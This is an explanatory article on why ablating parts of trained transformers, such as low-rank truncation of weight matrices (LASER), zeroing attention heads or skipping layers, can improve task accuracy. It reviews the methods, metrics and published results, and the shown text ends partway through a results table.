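# Why removing part of a trained neural network can improve its predictions

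## What is a model component, and what does it mean to remove one?

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps that use weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Researchers often study a trained network by removing one part, running the rest and measuring the difference. The network usually does worse or hardly changes, but occasionally it gets more questions of a certain kind right without further training.

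"Component" here means any part of a network that someone can remove on its own, from a whole layer down to a few directions inside one weight matrix. An ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative one, and measures the change in the network's behaviour. The ablation is beneficial if it raises the network's score on a stated task and metric. Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

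### How a transformer reaches a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. To produce a paragraph, the model repeats this prediction, adding one token at a time.

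Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called its embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the original embedding remains part of the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

Two kinds of unit add to the stream, attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer has several heads working in parallel. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately, so if a prediction depends on a name ten words back, some attention head must have carried it forward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)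 reports that feed-forward layers often retrieve facts, but that this role is not a fixed one.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole computation as a sum:

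logits = (embedding + all head outputs + all feed-forward outputs) × unembedding matrix

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Each component therefore contributes separately to every token's logit, and to a first approximation, removing a component removes one term from the sum.

Treating the output as a sum of the components' contributions is only an approximation, for two reasons. Transformers rescale the stream's vector before each layer (layer normalisation), and as Barez and colleagues note, the contributions add up only if one holds the rescaling factor fixed. Later components also take the stream as their input, so removing an early component changes what the later ones compute.

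Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes none of them. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, its share of their combined probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the logit difference as the natural unit for measuring a component's effect. A component that adds 1 to the difference adds 1 regardless of what the other components contribute, but how much it changes the probability depends on the probability they had already produced.

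### Ways of taking a part out

The obvious way to remove a term from a sum is to set it to zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies a component's output by 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it, just before the output joins the residual stream, and leaves every weight unchanged. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this method, called zero ablation, to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 switched off the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early Google language model, one at a time.

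*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so removing a component means replacing its output with some other value. Zero is one option, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as arbitrary rather than neutral. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text. The later layers were trained with that vector always present, so replacing it with zero gives them an input unlike anything in training.

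Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The choice of reference set therefore strongly affects what mean ablation removes. For example, if every prompt in the set ends with the same words, the average preserves whatever the component does in response to those words.

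Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input, drawn at random, so the value is realistic but comes from the wrong text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can lose information about the actual input, which they call deletion, or insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head output taken from a sentence about Rome may raise the score of "Italy" in a sentence about Madrid. Their method searches for the constant that does the least damage, which keeps spoofing to a minimum. This affects how much an experimenter can infer about a component's function.

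Skipping a layer means zero-ablating all of its attention heads and its feed-forward part together, so the stream reaches the next layer unchanged. This is possible because every layer's input and output are vectors of the same size. If the experimenter zeroes only the attention heads, the feed-forward part still runs, but on an input that lacks what the heads would have added.

Low-rank truncation works inside a single weight matrix. Any matrix W is a sum of simple pieces, which a standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds:

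W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input vector points along one direction, vᵢ, multiplies that by a number, the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the resulting amount along another direction, uᵢ. The pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest, and truncation to rank r keeps the first r and discards the rest. By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, which Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) cite in *The Truth is in There*, no matrix of rank r or less is closer to W than the truncated one. Their method, LASER (Layer-Selective Rank Reduction), truncates individual matrices, selected by how truncation affects task accuracy.

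"Closer" refers to the matrices themselves. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, points out that the error that matters in practice is in the matrix's output on real inputs. A piece with a small singular value can still be important if typical inputs point strongly along its vᵢ.

### Pruning, and what counts as better

Truncation also saves space. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, but storing its ten largest pieces takes only about 20,000. Engineers remove parts of networks to reduce storage and computation, and call it pruning when they delete weights or whole units. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks can often lose over 90% of their weights with very little drop in accuracy.

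Pruning and ablation may involve the same operation on a network, but their aims differ. Someone who prunes a network looks for parts whose removal changes nothing, takes out as many as possible, and may well retrain the network afterwards to repair the damage. Ablation is meant to show what a part does, so the researcher changes that part and holds the rest of the weights fixed. Retraining would make it harder to tell which effects came from the change itself. Sharma and colleagues mention earlier work in which pruned networks generalised better, but only after retraining, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training.

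Whether the network has improved depends on the measure. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right, commonly by giving the correct option the highest score. A correct answer with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

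Perplexity is e raised to the average log-loss over a text. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) describes it more intuitively as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, but gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. For example, probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 on two successive tokens give a perplexity of 4, and so do 1/4 and 1/4.

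The measures can also disagree. Xu compressed models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families by low-rank methods and compared perplexity with accuracy. The correlation was 0.77 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compares GPTQ and AWQ, two ways of storing weights at lower precision, on financial tasks. GPTQ had better perplexity but did worse on questions that required numerical answers. A claim that an ablation "improves the model" is therefore incomplete without the task and the metric.

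Researchers must also choose what to compare the ablated model with. Li and Janson measure its agreement with the intact model's predictions, and mention agreement with the correct answers as a common alternative. Their choice suits their purpose, which is to measure how much a component matters. But it gives the intact model a perfect score, so any change in the predictions counts as damage. Finding a beneficial ablation therefore requires comparing the predictions with the correct answers.

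### Two continuations of one prompt

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) uses the prompt "Madrid is located in", which could continue with "the" or "Spain". A model can predict "the" from the last word alone, because "the" often follows "in" in English. To predict "Spain", it has to combine "Madrid" with "located in".

A prediction of the first kind is a distributional association. Chen and colleagues define it as depending only on the last token, but say the definition could be extended to a few tokens. The broader definition is more useful. Such associations are about the easiest thing for a language model to learn. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, and the best it can do is approximate how often one token follows another.

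Chen and colleagues use the term "in-context reasoning" for predictions that combine several tokens of the prompt, possibly far apart. Some of these predictions require little reasoning in the usual sense, such as completing "John gave a book to" with "Mary" when Mary has appeared earlier in the story.

Parametric memory is what a model can state from its weights when the prompt does not supply it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects it with closed-book tests, in which the model answers without consulting a source. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) contrasts it with activation memory, the information that a model holds temporarily after processing a prompt. These categories overlap. The fact that Madrid is in Spain is stored in the weights, but the model needs more than one token of the prompt to retrieve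 it. Chen and colleagues concede that factual recall could be seen as association, but they class it as reasoning because the last token alone would suggest "the". Both "the" and "Spain" draw on what the model learned in training, so the contest between them is not one between memory and reasoning in the everyday sense.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. "After 'in', predict 'the'" is a shortcut in this sense because it is often right in ordinary text but gives the wrong answer to a question about which country Madrid is in.

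### A worked example

Suppose a model processes the Madrid prompt, and its components add up to the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "the". In this example, with invented numbers, the attention heads contribute +2.0, a late feed-forward layer contributes −3.0, and everything else contributes +0.5. The total is −0.5, so between these two tokens "Spain" gets a probability of 0.38 and the model answers "the".

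Zeroing the feed-forward layer leaves a total of +2.5. Mean ablation replaces the layer's contribution with its average over a reference set, so if that average is −1.0, the total is +1.5. The table holds the other contributions fixed, although they may change in a real network, and it covers only the two tokens.

| Late feed-forward layer | Its contribution | Total | Probability of "Spain" | Log-loss if "Spain" is correct | Log-loss if "the" is correct |
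|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −3.0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | +2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.58 |
| Mean ablation | −1.0 | +1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.70 |

Barez and colleagues define the effect of a component as the score before the intervention minus the score after it. With the logit difference as the score, the layer's effect is −3.0 under zero ablation and −2.0 under mean ablation. The negative values mean that removal helped. The two effects differ by 1.0 because mean ablation keeps the layer's average contribution. Resampling would give a different effect on every draw. For example, a contribution of −2.5, taken from another prompt that ends in "in", would give the two tokens equal logits.

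The size of the effect therefore depends on the replacement, although accuracy on this one question is the same under zero and mean ablation because both change the answer from wrong to right. Whether removal helps or hurts depends on the task. If the text continues "the centre of Spain", the correct next token is "the", and the intact model has the lowest loss of the three.

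## What happens when one weight matrix is cut down to low rank?

In December 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that cutting one weight matrix down to low rank could improve the accuracy of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They tested the model on questions from CounterFact, a collection of facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. GPT-J answered 13.1% of the questions correctly before the change and 24.0% after it, with no further training.

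### How LASER chooses a matrix

Three choices define each truncation in the LASER method: the type of matrix (τ), the layer (ℓ) and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep (ρ). Each layer of a transformer has four matrices in its attention part and two in its feed-forward part. In the feed-forward part, the input matrix turns the vector from the residual stream into a longer one. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each number in that vector, and the output matrix converts the result back to the original length.

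The truncation that raised GPT-J to 24.0% cut the input matrix in layer 27, the model's last layer (numbering starts at 0), to 1% of its maximum rank. That maximum is 4,096, so 40 pieces remain.

No theory predicts which truncation will help, so Sharma and colleagues search by trial and error. They limit most of their searches to the feed-forward matrices, where early tests had shown the largest gains, and try seven values of ρ between 0.9 and 0.01. GPT-J has 28 layers with two such matrices in each, which makes 28 × 2 × 7 = 392 candidates. They measure each candidate's accuracy on 20% of a dataset, pick the best and report its accuracy on the other 80%. They repeat the search for every task and usually end up with a different truncation, so LASER produces a specialised model for each task rather than one that is better at everything.

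Sharma and colleagues also combine truncations. They work greedily through the feed-forward matrices, starting with the last layers and the most severe cuts. On CounterFact, this took GPT-J from 24.0% to 29.2%. The first figure is ordinary accuracy, but they label the second "top-10 accuracy", which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. If the label is right, the two figures are not comparable.

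### Results on three models

Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-J, Llama 2 (Meta's 7-billion-weight model from 2023) and RoBERTa, a smaller and older model that fills in blanks in text. All three are now several generations out of date. The table gives their accuracy in per cent before and after the best single truncation.

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (complete a fact) | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
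| WikidataQA (complete a fact) | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| HotPotQA (combine several facts) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER (is a claim true?) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer true?) | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Bios Gender (infer it from a biography) | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Bios Profession (infer it from a biography) | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
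| Epistemic reasoning (does one statement about beliefs follow from another?) | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |

The gains are uneven. Of the 24 combinations of model and task, five improved by more than ten points and another five changed by less than one. Results on HotPotQA, which requires longer answers, barely changed for any model. On CounterFact, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analyse most closely, only GPT-J had a large gain, and it also had the lowest starting accuracy. In several cases accuracy rose while log-loss got worse.

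Sharma and colleagues also tried LASER on a small transformer that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They had trained the transformer on a million optimally played games. LASER raised the share of puzzles it solved from 50.67% to 53%. They suggest the gain was small either because the effect is specific to text or because it needs a larger model.

The *LASER* project's website reports a gain of five to six points on CounterFact for Phi-1.5, another language model, but notes that nothing guarantees an improvement in general. In an independent test, however, *Attention Speaks Volumes* (2024) applied LASER to GPT-J to reduce its reliance on social stereotypes when answering questions that compare two people, and found "very minimal improvements" across a wide range of ranks. The paper suggests that LASER cleans up what the feed-forward layers store, but does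 not necessarily control what the attention heads carry forward from the names of the people being compared.

### Where the gains occur

Truncating a feed-forward matrix in GPT-J made predictions on CounterFact worse in early layers and better from around layer 20. Attention matrices could also be truncated severely, but with little gain. Llama 2's best truncations were all in the last quarter of its layers. GPT-J's were mostly late too, but the one with the largest gain in the table, for Bios Gender, was in layer 14, in the middle of the network.

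RoBERTa does not fit this pattern. Five of its eight best truncations were in the first four of its 12 layers, and most kept 40% to 90% of the rank, compared with 1% for most of GPT-J's. Its gains were also smaller. "Late feed-forward layers" therefore describes the two larger models well, but there is little evidence that it is a general rule for transformers.

Where truncation helps, accuracy rises steadily as more pieces are removed, then falls. On CounterFact, the drop came when Sharma and colleagues removed 99.95% of the rank, which leaves two pieces out of 4,096. They also report that before that drop, GPT-J gains correct answers as the cut gets larger without losing any it already had. Random disturbance would be more likely to gain some correct answers and lose others.

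Deleting the matrix entirely can work better than keeping it whole, but truncating it works better still. So the largest pieces help with the task, but the remaining pieces do enough harm to outweigh that benefit.

A matrix's "effective rank" estimates how many of its directions carry appreciable weight, based on how evenly its singular values are spread. The best truncations of GPT-J went far below the effective rank, and much further than storage considerations would suggest. They therefore removed substantial parts of the matrix, not just directions with near-zero singular values.

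The effect may not depend on singular values either. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues instead set the weights smallest in magnitude to zero. GPT-J again improved on CounterFact when they did this in late feed-forward layers, though they tried it only on this model and dataset. An explanation that relies on special properties of singular directions would also have to account for this result.

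### What the discarded directions contain

Sharma and colleagues investigated which answers improve. GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how many of its documents mention both the subject and the answer of each CounterFact question. The gains were mostly on facts with few such documents, although later work on rare facts suggests the opposite. Part of the pattern may arise because a model is likely to know more of the common facts already, which leaves less room for improvement.

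GPT-J also became more consistent. CounterFact has three differently worded prompts for each fact. Among questions that GPT-J already answered correctly, the share it got right in every wording rose by about 25 percentage points. This gain is harder to explain as recovering missing facts, since GPT-J could already produce these answers.

Sharma and colleagues then reversed the truncation, keeping only the small pieces that LASER discards, and looked at questions that the intact model got wrong and the truncated model got right. For example, given the prompt "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of", GPT-J answers "the" with the whole matrix, "Dutch" (the correct answer) with only the large pieces, and "French" with only the small ones.

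| Prompt | Large pieces only | Small pieces only |
|---|---|---|
| The original language of Hussar Ballad is | Russian | Portuguese |
| Emmanuelle Devos's profession is a | Actor | Teacher |
| The native language of Isaac Massa is | Dutch | The |
| The twin city of Wellington is | Sydney | Of |

In the first two rows, the small pieces give a wrong answer of the right type, while in the last two they give a common word that does not answer the question.

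Sharma and colleagues propose that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word, a sort of "average answer". They describe truncation as denoising because it removes the conflict. As an invented example, suppose the large pieces contribute 5 to the logit of "Dutch", 1 to "French" and 4 to "the", and the small pieces contribute 1, 5 and 4. With either set alone, a language has the highest logit. The totals are 6, 6 and 8, so "the" is highest when both sets are included.

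This arithmetic applies to the output matrix, whose pieces add up in the residual stream (ignoring the rescaling before the logits). It is only a loose analogy for the input matrix, because a nonlinear function follows that matrix, so the combined effect of two sets of pieces is not the sum of their separate effects. Twenty of the 24 best truncations were of input matrices.

Cases like Isaac Massa's can also be explained without the clash. If the small pieces favour "The" on their own, they can outweigh the correct answer. Chen and colleagues develop this second possibility and treat the generic word as one the feed-forward layer learned from word pairs.

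"Noise" is a questionable name for either mechanism. Random errors in the weights would be unlikely to produce "Portuguese" when the question asks for a language. The small pieces seem to contain real information about which words fit, but not enough to identify the right one. The truncated models were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of what the small pieces contain is useful elsewhere.

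*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) offers some indirect support for the denoising idea. It trains networks on data in which 60% of the labels are noisy, using a penalty that pushes small singular values towards zero. Accuracy on clean test data was up to 17.78 points higher for handwritten digits and 4.59 points higher across four language tasks than with the usual penalty, which does not single out small values. A bias towards low rank can evidently limit how much a network memorises wrong labels. But these labels were corrupted on purpose, and the penalty acted throughout training, so the result does not show that GPT-J's small pieces hold memorised errors.

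Sharma and colleagues leave open why small pieces come to hold competing answers during training, why this happens in late feed-forward layers in particular, and how it depends on the model's architecture.

### A faster search with 100 examples

LASER's search is expensive because it runs a fifth of the dataset through the model for every candidate. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, try to find the promising matrices first. They calculate how the loss on a small set of examples would respond to a slight change in each singular value:

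∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀ G vᵢ

L is the loss, and G is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to each weight, which standard training software computes in one backward pass. If the derivative of L with respect to σᵢ is positive, shrinking σᵢ slightly would lower the loss, which suggests that this piece is harmful. (The written procedure in *Compress to Impress* has the opposite sign and treats negative values as evidence for removal. That makes sense if the values represent the direction of the training update, which is minus the derivative.) Sreeram and colleagues add up the evidence for removal over the twenty smallest singular values of each matrix, then search only the few matrices where the total is largest. They never use the gradient to update the weights.

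A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but truncation sets thousands of singular values to zero at once, so the formula can only provide a shortlist of truncations to test. Measuring the model's accuracy after each truncation on the list uses 100 examples instead of 20% of the data.

They also change how the matrix is truncated. Different rows may contain different kinds of features, and a single set of directions would then suit none of them well. They therefore cut the matrix into 2, 4, 8 or 16 blocks of consecutive rows, truncate each block separately and stack the results. The table compares LASER with two versions of their method on GPT-J. One uses row blocks with a full search, and the other, the fast version, combines row blocks, the gradient shortlist and 100 examples.

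| Task | LASER | Row blocks, full search | Row blocks, fast search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 24.0 | 24.5 | 24.2 |
| WikidataQA | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| HotPotQA | 19.5 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| FEVER | 56.2 | 57.8 | 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 55.6 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| Bios Gender | 97.5 | 97.7 | 88.4 |
| Bios Profession | 82.1 | 82.3 | 77.5 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 38.3 | 62.9 | 62.2 |

Sreeram and colleagues report gains of up to 24.6 points. The largest gain is on one dataset, epistemic reasoning, where LASER scores 38.3% and their method scores 62.9%. On the other seven datasets, row blocks with a full search add about 0.6 points on average. The fast version is 52 times faster than LASER and on average 0.95 points more accurate across all eight datasets, but it is 2.3 points less accurate on average when epistemic reasoning is excluded.

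Plain LASER can achieve the large gain without row blocks. It reaches 62.6% on epistemic reasoning if one chooses the truncation using 100 random examples instead of the first 20% of the dataset. Sreeram and colleagues suggest that the dataset is small and noisy, and that the first 20% was misleading.

GPT-J may have improved only by switching from always giving one answer to always giving the other. The task has two possible answers, and GPT-J and RoBERTa both scored exactly 37.1% before any change, although they are very different models. That would happen if each gave the same answer to every question. GPT-J's best score after truncation is 62.9%, which is what it would get by always giving the other answer. The accuracies cannot prove this explanation, but if it is true, the largest gain in *Compress to Impress* involved no reasoning. Llama 2's improvement from 44.8% to 63.4% would look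 weaker too, because it ends only half a point above what a constant answer would score.

When Sreeram and colleagues added the shortlist to plain LASER and kept everything else the same, GPT-J's accuracy on Bios Gender was 81.0% instead of 97.5%, so the shortlist must have left out the matrix that the full search had found. Using only 100 examples in an otherwise full LASER search removed nearly all of the gain on FEVER. On RoBERTa, the fast version gained 2.9 points over the unmodified model, slightly less than LASER's 3.3, and gained nothing on epistemic reasoning.

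The results also give little support to the theory behind the row blocks. If rows fall into groups with different features, finding those groups should work better than cutting the matrix at arbitrary places. When Sreeram and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa, accuracy changed on only one of the eight datasets, from 52.7% to 53.5%. Trying more ways to truncate a matrix also gives more chances to find one that scores well, which could explain small gains even if no such groups exist. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) instead arranges the weights in a three-dimensional array before truncating them. This method scores 0.40 points higher than LASER when it changes one feed-forward matrix and 0.40 points lower when it changes both.

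Sreeram and colleagues think 100 examples are often enough because truncation mainly adapts the model to the format of the questions, which repeats throughout a dataset. A different explanation is that LASER uncovers weakly learned facts. A model that stops answering "the" and starts naming languages has adapted to the format, but to name the right language it must also have learned the fact. Both explanations could therefore apply on CounterFact, while adapting to the format alone might account for much of the gain on tasks with only two answers.

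### Evidence that small singular values matter

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found cases where removing the small pieces of a matrix does harm, which would not be expected if those pieces were mostly noise. They start from a result in random matrix theory that the singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers follow a known curve, the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. A network's weights are random before training, so any departures from this curve in a trained matrix are probably the result of training.

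They examined BERT, Pythia (a language model with 410 million weights) and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Many matrices had singular values above the curve's upper limit, as expected. Some, including Pythia's feed-forward matrices, also departed from the curve at their smallest singular values. The directions belonging to the largest and smallest values tended to line up with directions along which the layer's real inputs vary, while those belonging to the middle values did not, so even the smallest pieces could matter.

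Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They removed one group at a time from every matrix of a given type, for example all the feed-forward input matrices in Pythia, and measured perplexity on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity by far the most. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle.

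The experiments differ in several important ways, so this result does not necessarily contradict LASER. Perplexity on books depends on every token, including the places where "the" is correct. A direction that favours "the" after "is" may help in those places but hurt predictions on CounterFact, where the correct answer is never "the". Sharma and colleagues also found that perplexity got slightly worse, so the two sets of results agree on this measure.

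Staats and colleagues also changed every layer at once, whereas LASER usually changes one matrix out of many, selected because changing it helped. Truncating GPT-J's early feed-forward layers did harm, so a cut across all layers could easily do net harm even if it helped in the last few. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) gives an extreme example of how directions that look minor in each matrix can be essential in combination. It takes small models that have learned an algorithm and truncates the changes that training made to all of their internal matrices together. At rank 50, the truncated changes retain about 88% of their "energy", the sum of the squared singular values, yet the models perform no better than chance. They begin to recover only at a rank of 80 to 100.

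A LASER truncation to 1% of the rank keeps only the 40 or so largest pieces, so it removes most of the top tenth and the middle of the range as well as the smallest pieces. If predictions on a task improve, the removed pieces were harmful on balance for that task. The smallest pieces may not have caused the harm, and could even be useful.

Staats and colleagues reconcile the findings differently, by pointing to fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. They fine-tuned BERT on yes/no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but removing them after fine-tuning cut accuracy sharply. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth. Staats and colleagues conclude that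 small singular values matter mainly in fine-tuned models, and that Sharma and colleagues saw gains from removing them because their models were not fine-tuned.

The experiment does not quite support this conclusion, because fine-tuning after the removal can repair the damage, and LASER involves no such repair. The smallest values also did matter in their own Pythia result, which came from a model without fine-tuning. They also suggest that removing small pieces may improve reasoning by undoing alignment, the training that makes a model follow its developers' intentions, but GPT-J had no alignment training.

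The different metrics and choices of matrices are enough to explain the different results, so neither result needs to be rejected. Testing whether they conflict would require removing only the smallest tenth of the singular values from a matrix where LASER improves predictions, such as the input matrix in GPT-J's last layer, and measuring both perplexity and accuracy on CounterFact.

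## What happens when whole attention heads or layers are removed?

LASER changes a single matrix inside a layer. The first signs that removing larger parts could help came from Michel, Levy and Neubig's *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), in which they zeroed attention heads one at a time in BERT and in a model that translates English into French. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Of the 96 heads in the part that reads the English sentence, only eight had a statistically significant effect on the score when removed individually. For four of those eight, removal raised the score, by at most 0.24 points.

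Most heads could be removed individually without hurting performance much, but not all at once. Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before their scores fell sharply. The effect of removing several heads is evidently not the sum of their individual effects, perhaps because some heads do the same job and can replace one another.

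Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, trained BERT further on seven language tasks and then disabled attention heads. A head normally computes how much to take from each token. They made these amounts equal, so a disabled head still passed on a plain average of all the tokens. On every task, disabling some heads raised the score, and the gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points depending on the task. Disabling all 12 heads of the first layer added 3.2 points to the intact model's score of 64.6% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another.

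On RTE and on a test of recognising paraphrases, disabling a random head improved results on average. These two tasks had the smallest datasets of the seven, with 2,700 and 5,800 examples. If disabling almost any head helps, the cause is unlikely to be a few harmful heads. The whole model may have fitted a small training set too closely, so that almost any disturbance helped. Kovaleva and colleagues also don't mention using separate data to choose heads, and the best of 144 results on the same data will tend to overstate the improvement.

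### A search for harmful heads

*Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, October 2026) asks whether, for a given model and task, there is a small set of heads whose removal raises accuracy, including on questions not used to choose them. The paper mentions earlier successes in narrower settings, such as removing heads from a multilingual model to improve its performance in one language.

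They tested versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 with about 3 billion weights each, almost 30 times as many as BERT. The Llama model has 672 heads and the other two have 576. They allowed up to three heads to go, but 576 heads form nearly 32 million sets of three, so they searched in two stages:

1. Zero each head alone, measure accuracy on a "discovery set" of questions and keep the ten heads whose removal helps most.
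2. Test all 45 pairs and 120 triples that these ten heads can form, and choose the set with the highest accuracy, single heads included.

If two sets tie, the search picks the one that turns fewer correct answers into wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues then kept that choice fixed and compared the ablated model with the intact one on separate test questions. The discovery sets had 2,000 questions, or 374 for the programming task, and the test sets had between 500 and 10,042. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

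| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (simple calculations) | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag (choose an ending) | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| MBPP (write a short Python program) | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All twelve scores rose. The largest gain was SmolLM3's 13.1 points in arithmetic, which eliminated 44% of its errors. Llama gained 6.3 points in arithmetic and 5.2 in programming. The other nine gains were more typical, at between 1.3 and 2.5 points.

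The separate test questions make this better evidence than the BERT results, because luck in choosing the heads should not carry over to new questions. (Whether each of the smaller gains exceeds the chance variation in its own test set is a further matter.)

The search can miss heads whose removal helps only when other heads are removed too, because a head reaches the second stage only if removing it alone works well. A failed search would therefore not show that a model has no harmful heads. Nguyen and colleagues say they have not established how much the chosen heads would vary with different discovery questions. The experiment also does not show what the heads compute. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can produce a harmful head in a simplified model with two conflicting tasks, but they do not claim that this explains the gains in the table.

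### Removing layers greedily

Each layer of Llama 3.2 3B contains 24 attention heads and a feed-forward network, so removing a whole layer measures the net effect of many components, some of which may help predictions while others harm them.

Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, developed a method for choosing which layers to remove, called TALE (Task-Aware Layer Elimination). It is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single step each time and never goes back:

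1. Skip each layer in turn and measure the model's accuracy on a set of validation questions.
2. Permanently delete the layer whose absence gives the highest accuracy.
3. Repeat with the shortened model, and stop when accuracy falls more than 8% below that of the original.

A model with 32 layers needs 32 tests in the first round, 31 in the second, and so on. Naim and colleagues keep the most accurate model found and the shortest one that roughly matches the original. The search took one to three hours on a single graphics processor. In the cases they checked, increasing the validation set from 500 to 1,000 questions did not change which layers TALE removed.

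The experiments tested five models on nine tasks. The table gives accuracy for the four larger models before and after the best removal, with the number of deleted layers in brackets. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and the other three have 32.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Lucie 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.0 → 90.4 (5) | 90.0 → 93.2 (3) | 83.8 → 85.6 (5) | 74.4 → 75.8 (6) |
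| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.4 → 80.6 (4) | 86.6 → 92.0 (2) | 76.2 → 79.1 (6) | 46.0 → 51.5 (7) |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 85.4 → 85.9 (3) | 81.9 → 83.9 (4) | 81.3 → 84.4 (4) | 53.0 → 74.0 (5) |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.8 → 53.8 (1) | 68.1 → 71.0 (5) | 39.4 → 40.8 (2) | 13.0 → 54.0 (8) |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.9 → 73.8 (3) | 80.3 → 84.4 (2) | 61.0 → 64.4 (4) | 54.2 → 68.6 (3) |
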